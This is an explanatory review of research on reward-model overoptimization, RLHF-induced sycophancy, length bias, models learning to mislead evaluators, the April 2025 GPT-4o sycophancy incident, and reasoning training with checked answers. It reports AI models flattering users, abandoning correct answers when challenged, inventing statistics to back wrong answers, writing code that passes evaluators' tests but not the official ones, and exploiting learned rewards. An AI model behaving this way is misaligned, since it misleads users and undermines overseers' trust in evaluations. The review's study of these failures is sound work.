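Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Testing this for reward models would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. Then they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter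 GPT-3 model with PPO, using each proxy's scores as the reward, and checked the gold score of its answers during training.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, levelled off and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the model it started from, this formula fits the gold score well:

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

The starting model's score is set to 0. The parameter α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they fade. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty in InstructGPT's objective.) The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, and all the improvement is gone by d = 7.4, though a developer who watched only the proxy score would not see the loss.

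Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

They blamed the decline mostly on answers drifting away from the kind that the proxy had learned to judge. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length even where it no longer helps. They had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT. The decline also occurs with methods other than PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences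 in place of the gold score.

The gold model was itself only a model of what raters like. The experiment therefore measured how far a reward model can diverge from raters' preferences, but it could not detect errors that raters would approve of, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged.

### Sycophancy in the assistants of 2023

One such error is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models trained with RLHF multiple-choice questions from imaginary users, who first described themselves and their views on politics, philosophy or language research. The models tended to choose the answer that matched the user's views.

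In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2) in ordinary exchanges. The assistants praised a poem, an argument or a maths solution more when the user claimed to like it, and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. It fell most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4.

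They were also easy to talk out of a correct answer. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, but when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

To see whether human ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data. They used GPT-4 to label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature influenced raters' choices when the others were equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently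 among the most predictive features. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

The researchers also wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the sycophantic replies were the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the raters weren't allowed to look anything up.

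### How much comes from preference training

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and during that training it became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from that training to pick the best of several answers from another model, two kinds of sycophancy declined. They concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) probably contribute to sycophancy as well.

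*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. It measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, how often the model sided with a user's stated opinion (50% would be neutral), and how often the model flattered or indulged people who asked for advice. The table gives the rates in percent.

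| Behaviour | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
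| Flatters or indulges | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the rate in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Preference training made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 better at sticking to a correct answer.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it doesn't fully rule out human preferences as a cause. The models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers used DPO or a related method instead of PPO. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the text used for supervised fine-tuning, so raters' preferences may have entered through that text. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in all three preference datasets scored higher than the rejected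 ones on a pattern of internal activity that they had linked to sycophancy.

How much raters favour agreeable answers depends on who the raters are and what they are asked. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), the more agreeable answer won a larger share of comparisons than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture the values of people in five countries.

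Agreement is often the right response, and much of the preference for it appeared when the user had a valid point. But when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement on Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment.

### When preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes matters worse. They started from the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, in which the old probability of each answer is multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β now again means the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a user states a false belief, and every possible answer either agrees or corrects it. Then:

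new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers)

Training increases sycophancy exactly when that fraction is above 1. If the penalty is strong, training changes little, and the outcome depends on whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. If the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can decide the outcome.

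Suppose a model agrees with an error half the time and corrects it otherwise. Every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth is charming enough to score 5. Agreement has the lower average score, 0.5, and training with a β of 10 reduces its probability from 50% to 49%. With a β of 1, its probability rises to 85%. Raters who usually favour the truth can therefore produce a sycophantic model if they score an occasional flattering answer very highly. Training has much less agreement to amplify if the model almost never agreed with the error beforehand.

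Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user leaned toward a wrong answer. For each question, they had models write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, which may be why Yang and colleagues saw it increase in some comparisons and decrease in others.

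The theory also yields a remedy, which is to subtract β × log(fraction) from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. This penalty, about 1.8 points in the example with a β of 1, returns agreement to its old rate and otherwise changes the model as little as possible. The paper does not test it in training. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, because a language model trained against an unreliable one could learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

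### Longer answers

The comparison of text-davinci-003 with its predecessor left open whether raters had liked its answers or just their length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined this question using 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained on three sets of preferences. The preference labels came from human judgments in WebGPT, votes on a technical forum in Stack, and an automatic procedure in RLCD.

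They grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group, to separate improvement at a given length from improvement that comes with writing more. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. OpenAI models, standing in for human raters, compared the results with the SFT model's answers.

| Data | Average tokens, SFT | Average tokens, PPO | Reward gain not due to length | PPO preferred to SFT | Length-only PPO preferred to SFT |
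|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward that counted only tokens did about as well as one learned from preferences, so the reward models had apparently learned little beyond length. The judges, however, were not simply favoring long answers. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the SFT model and submitted the longest, it won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer on average than those from length-only training. Length-only training probably also made answers more descriptive, because it rewarded length while the KL penalty discouraged repetition and rambling.

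Attempts to correct the bias toward long answers only partly succeeded. Subtracting a penalty for length often stopped PPO from raising the reward at all. Balancing the WebGPT data so that long answers were preferred no more often than short ones cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

### Answers that persuade without being right

The more serious worry is that a model will learn to make its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with paid evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Thirty-five people had three minutes each to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct. They could see the model's choice and its argument. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

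The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on human judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the checks the students tended to make.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
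|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were correct barely more often than before. On the reading task, the trained model backed wrong answers with invented statistics and argued consistently, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

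The reading result has not held up well. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models had never seen the story. The language model had seen only a short piece of it, which in about 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain the answer. A model trained under those conditions could still learn to sound right, even though it couldn't learn to answer correctly. In their rerun, the model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

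They then supplied the full text, switched to a newer Llama model and prompted it to write a chain of thought. With these changes, RLHF with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the text again and withheld it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell during training. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference, and the other changes, which they did not test separately, explain the rest. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study.

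The programming experiment is less affected, although its code cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense solutions. Wen and colleagues showed what can happen when the reward does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but not that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that production systems have already responded to that incentive when companies trained them on feedback from users instead of hired raters.

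### Less varied answers

Conjecture's early report of "mode collapse" concerned a model that had not been trained with RLHF. Better evidence came in 2023, when Robert Kirk and colleagues reported that RLHF makes a model's outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning does.

One explanation is that raters prefer familiar answers. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) recounts, Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that people favour answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose the reward includes a familiarity bonus of a × log π_SFT(y), where π_SFT(y) is the probability of answer y before RLHF, and β is the weight of the penalty for departing from those earlier probabilities. At the optimum, the probabilities of equally good answers are proportional to π_SFT(y) raised to the power 1 + a/β. If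 a is four times β, two equally good jokes that a model used to tell 60% and 40% of the time end up at 88% and 12%. A reward model that matched raters' preferences perfectly would not prevent this, because it would also reward familiarity.

Researchers disagree about which training stage most reduces the variety of a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that attributes the loss to the preference stage, after which 40 to 79% of TruthfulQA questions got answers that all meant the same thing, however often the model was asked. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites other work from the same year that found supervised fine-tuning to be a major cause. Both findings could be right, but for different models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning can make answers either too uniform or too varied,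 depending on the model and the data.

At least some of the variety remains in the model, and users can recover it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one method, verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, for example, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had updated it several times. The update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

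OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gave more detail. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update it had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

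OpenAI's tests had not caught the sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, and a model that had learned to seek approval would do well. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

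By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

The behaviour contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should act. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

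The GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of human feedback spoiling a widely used model, but it is unclear how much of the flattery the feedback caused. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The system prompt may also have contributed. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it before and after the rollback and to have found wording that could have encouraged the flattery. The ratings came from users judging replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings favor sycophancy more than those of independent raters, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that share it.

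### Repairs that keep human feedback

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a launch, and to give more weight to what its testers notice. These measures catch a bad model after training, but preventing one requires changing the feedback or how training uses it.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the obvious first remedies, better-chosen raters and clearer instructions, cannot succeed. It claims that a simple choice between two answers always blurs the difference between the better answer and the more agreeable one, however much data a company collects. The Meta study is evidence against such a strong claim, because its Community Alignment dataset also consists of choices between answers, and its annotators showed almost no overall preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting more data of that kind and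 checking before training that raters do not choose agreement too often when the user is wrong.

Collecting new feedback during training helps with over-optimization. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same amount of training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score if α and β stay the same across rounds. In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 2.7 from about 1.4 to 3.2. The gain comes from following the raters' judgments more closely, so it doesn't correct mistakes that the raters share.

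Raters need help with those. A second model can point out flaws in an answer, write tests for a program or argue the opposite side. Wen and colleagues list several such methods but note that researchers have rarely tried them on errors that are actually misleading. A simpler measure is to change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a request for truthful answers before Claude 2's reward model scored it, and the answers it then selected were less sycophantic.

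Replacing human raters with a model can bring back inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as empathy and social harmony, that tended to make an automatic judge favour agreement. They then trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions stressed those values than when the instructions played them down.

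Personalization carries a similar risk. OpenAI promised more of it in response to the GPT-4o episode, including a choice of default personalities. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Choosing a personality is different from supplying a profile, and a user could choose a blunt one, but models evidently become more likely to agree with users when given more information about them.

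Developers have also turned to rewards that depend on whether an answer is correct rather than on a rater's preference. These rewards did not fix sycophancy in the models that Yang and colleagues tested. Rewarding correct answers to maths problems does not train a model to disagree with users about politics. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were both trained in a final stage on automatically checked answers. During that stage, OLMo 3's rate of siding with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%, and its rate of giving up correct answers rose from 64% to 68%. Tülu 3 changed by less than 2 points on either measure.

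## Adding ability or bringing it out: from human preferences to checked answers, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, developers who wanted models to reason better increasingly turned from human preferences to automatic checks of the answer. This sharpened the old question of whether post-training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it has. GPT-4's exam scores barely changed after post-training, which suggests the latter. But those scores come from one model, whose post-training rewarded answers that people liked.

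### What the two views predict

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed and named the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (their word for post-training) teaches it which formats to use with people.

Others think post-training can teach much more than that. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Mingjie Liu and colleagues went further in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can reason about.

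If post-training only brings out abilities the base model already has, the base model should perform nearly as well as the trained model when given a well-chosen prompt. With enough attempts, it should also solve nearly every problem the trained model solves, because training would only have made its rare good answers common. If post-training adds abilities, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model cannot solve with any prompt or number of attempts. The number of attempts needs a practical limit, though, because a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write any solution.

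### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested their hypothesis by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these from websites, including highly rated answers on Stack Exchange and articles from wikiHow. They wrote most of the others themselves, in the tone of a helpful assistant.

Raters compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer to be as good or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4.

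A smaller experiment is more persuasive. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations, and the model often lost track of the user's request after a few turns. When the researchers added 30 conversations and retrained it, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. They tested each version on only ten conversations, but 30 examples are too few to teach a model to converse from scratch.

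The comparison with text-davinci-003 is weaker evidence, because LIMA was trained from a different base model. Human preferences also influenced LIMA's training, since Stack Exchange users had voted for the answers it imitated. In that respect the method resembles OpenAI's FeedME. The prompts asked for things like advice, recipes and comedy sketches, so they did little to test reasoning.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial models, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a weak answer. LIMA responded safely to only six of ten prompts with malicious intent. A thousand examples may be enough to make typical answers good but not to prevent the worst ones.

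### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how post-training changes a model's choice of each token. The chat version of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, the researchers gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

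The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic or cautionary, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" was also the base model's first choice. Lin and colleagues found similar patterns in two models trained without RLHF.

They then tried to replace post-training with a prompt containing general instructions and three example answers in the style of a polite, well-organised assistant. On 1,000 varied instructions, base models given this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat, the tuned versions their developers had released. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts this result, at least for ordinary requests.

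The token counts are less conclusive than they look because the base model was always given the chat model's earlier words. An answer that already begins "Thank you for asking! The" is easy to continue well. Without those words, the base model might have started with another question and never reached the answer. Changing a few tokens can therefore have a large effect.

### Style that hides a lack of ability

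In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues studied open models trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers. The models learned its style and got better at following instructions, but they fell short of ChatGPT on factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing these weaknesses.

This supports the hypothesis in that imitation did not give the weaker base models the abilities they lacked. But it also undermines the main evidence for LIMA, which came from crowd workers choosing the answer they liked better. They might not notice if a well-written answer was wrong.

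Raghavendra and colleagues avoided this problem by using tests with objective scores. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models of several sizes on growing numbers of examples. Performance on mathematics, programming and questions that require several facts followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data changed it by about the same factor. Zhou, Liu and colleagues had seen no improvement from up to 16 times as much data, but they had asked ChatGPT to rate how helpful the answers were, and such ratings can level off while reasoning continues to improve.

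*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes another test, in which researchers gave a base model only the superficial part of what an aligned model had learned. That was enough to make the base model's answers safe, but it still did worse than the aligned model on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, on which post-training had also improved GPT-4's score.

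None of this proves that post-training created an ability. A model that goes from solving a kind of problem one time in ten to nine times in ten will score much higher, even though it could already solve such problems sometimes.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures this by the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a chosen score on a task. For some tasks, a program of a few kilobytes was enough to adapt a pretrained model. But strong performance often required megabytes or gigabytes before post-training and less than a kilobyte afterwards. On this account, post-training makes it easy to reach good performance that pretraining already made possible. Both sides can claim support from this, since an ability that takes a gigabyte-long program to reach is hard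 to distinguish from a missing one.

Post-training can also make information harder to use. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), after post-training some models, including Gemma 3, had less information available at the point of answering, although the superficial alignment hypothesis still held for how they represented the text.

### Grading each step

Meanwhile, OpenAI was looking for a better training signal for reasoning than people's choices between two answers. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained the GPT-4 base model further on mathematical text and had it solve problems from MATH, a difficult mathematics benchmark. People then graded every step of its solutions.

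Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. They knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference solution. OpenAI mostly showed them solutions that its current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because each contained a mistake the model had missed. The final training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

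A reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%. If one of the ten drops to 20%, the score falls to about 13%, so a single bad step can greatly lower the score of a solution that otherwise looks good.

Lightman and colleagues compared this model with one trained only on whether the final answer was right. Each model picked the best of many solutions to the same problem. With up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the step-by-step model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On newer exam questions, with 100 solutions each, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

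Because the training sets differed, the researchers also ran smaller experiments that varied only the kind of grading. Grading each step again worked better than grading only the final answer. One reason is that step grading shows where the error is, whereas a wrong final answer shows only that there is one. Step grading also penalises solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer would reward.

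OpenAI used these rewards only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. So that model, without reinforcement learning, had written a correct answer to at least 78.2% of the test problems. A good reward model was needed to find those answers, some of which the first model produced only a few percent of the time.

Hiring people who can judge mathematical steps is expensive. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) cites this as a reason to automate the grading. The models that made reasoning training famous were trained more simply, mostly by checking their final answers.

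### Rewards from a checked answer

OpenAI's o1, which appeared in 2024, was among the first large-scale uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning, according to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this approach became central partly because software can check the outcome of many reasoning tasks. Rewards based on such checks are called verifiable rewards.

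*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero earned 1 point for a correct final answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. For programming problems, software ran the model's program on a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

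For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with those of the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all are properly formatted. The average correctness reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

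On AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. At 512 answers per step, it generated about 5.3 million answers, 20 times as many as InstructGPT did during its reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of doing so.

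Even DeepSeek describes this partly as bringing out abilities the model already had. It concludes that pretrained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that realising it takes hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human labelling. It notes that the base model's training data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models.

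### Why a check catches what a rater misses

If raters compare a short, correct solution with a polished one that contains a subtle error, they might spot the error in 40 of 100 comparisons and prefer the polished solution in the other 60. A reward model fitted to these choices would score the wrong solution about 0.41 points higher, because log(60/40) is about 0.41. Reinforcement learning would then make the wrong solution more common.

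A program that compares the final answer with a known solution gives a polished but wrong answer 0 every time. It would also give 0 to GPT-4's fluent but wrong decodings of shift ciphers. Because the program only compares final answers, confident wording can't raise the score.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training, but it still used them to make R1 pleasant to use. R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built the released model, R1, in several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The last stage combined rewards for checked answers with preference rewards. The table shows percentage scores before and after that stage.

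| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preferred answers) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero had nearly reached the final mathematics scores without any preference rewards. The last stage mostly improved scores on the two tests that measure which answers a judge prefers. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead the model to exploit them. For helpfulness, the preferences came from another DeepSeek model's judgments instead of direct human ratings.

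### Giving the base model more attempts

R1-Zero's gain on AIME could mean that it learned to solve new problems or that it became more reliable on problems the base model sometimes solved already. To tell these apart, Yue and colleagues gave base and trained models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy result, so they ran a larger number, n, and counted the correct ones, c. The estimate for one problem is:

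pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. If a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right, its pass@1 is 20%. For pass@3, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and in 56 of them all three are wrong, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

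Training can raise a model's pass@1 and lower its pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. But with 50 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in many open models, mostly from the Qwen 2.5 family, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the base models generally caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and often overtook them. For programming and images, the starting models had already been fine-tuned. On AIME 2024, one 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model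 also solved.

They also trained their own 7-billion-parameter model and tested it as training continued. The table gives its results, in percent, on problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
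| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Accuracy on a single attempt more than doubled, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts eventually fell. But the claim that base models "consistently" do better at large k is too strong. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256 on MATH-500, as were three on Omni-MATH. Their results are good evidence that this training made few new problems solvable, but weaker evidence that it always makes others unsolvable.

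Some correct answers could also be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the base model could occasionally guess without reasoning, and found a similar trend on the rest. They also read the solutions to the hardest of those problems. Of the six they could judge, the base model had at least one valid solution for five and the trained model for four. This sample is small, but the programming results are similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

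A model that answers a maths question correctly once in 256 attempts is of little use to the person asking, unless something can pick out the correct answer. So reinforcement learning can make such a model useful even if it only makes rare correct answers common.

### When post-training does add ability

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek had fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's reasoning, and it solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This contradicts the idea that post-training only teaches format.

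It also differs from the disappointing results of imitating ChatGPT. One likely reason is that R1's outputs contain long chains of reasoning, so the smaller model could learn how to solve a problem as well as how to present the answer. But distillation needs a stronger teacher. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes distillation as very effective for smaller models, but concludes that surpassing the teacher requires large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

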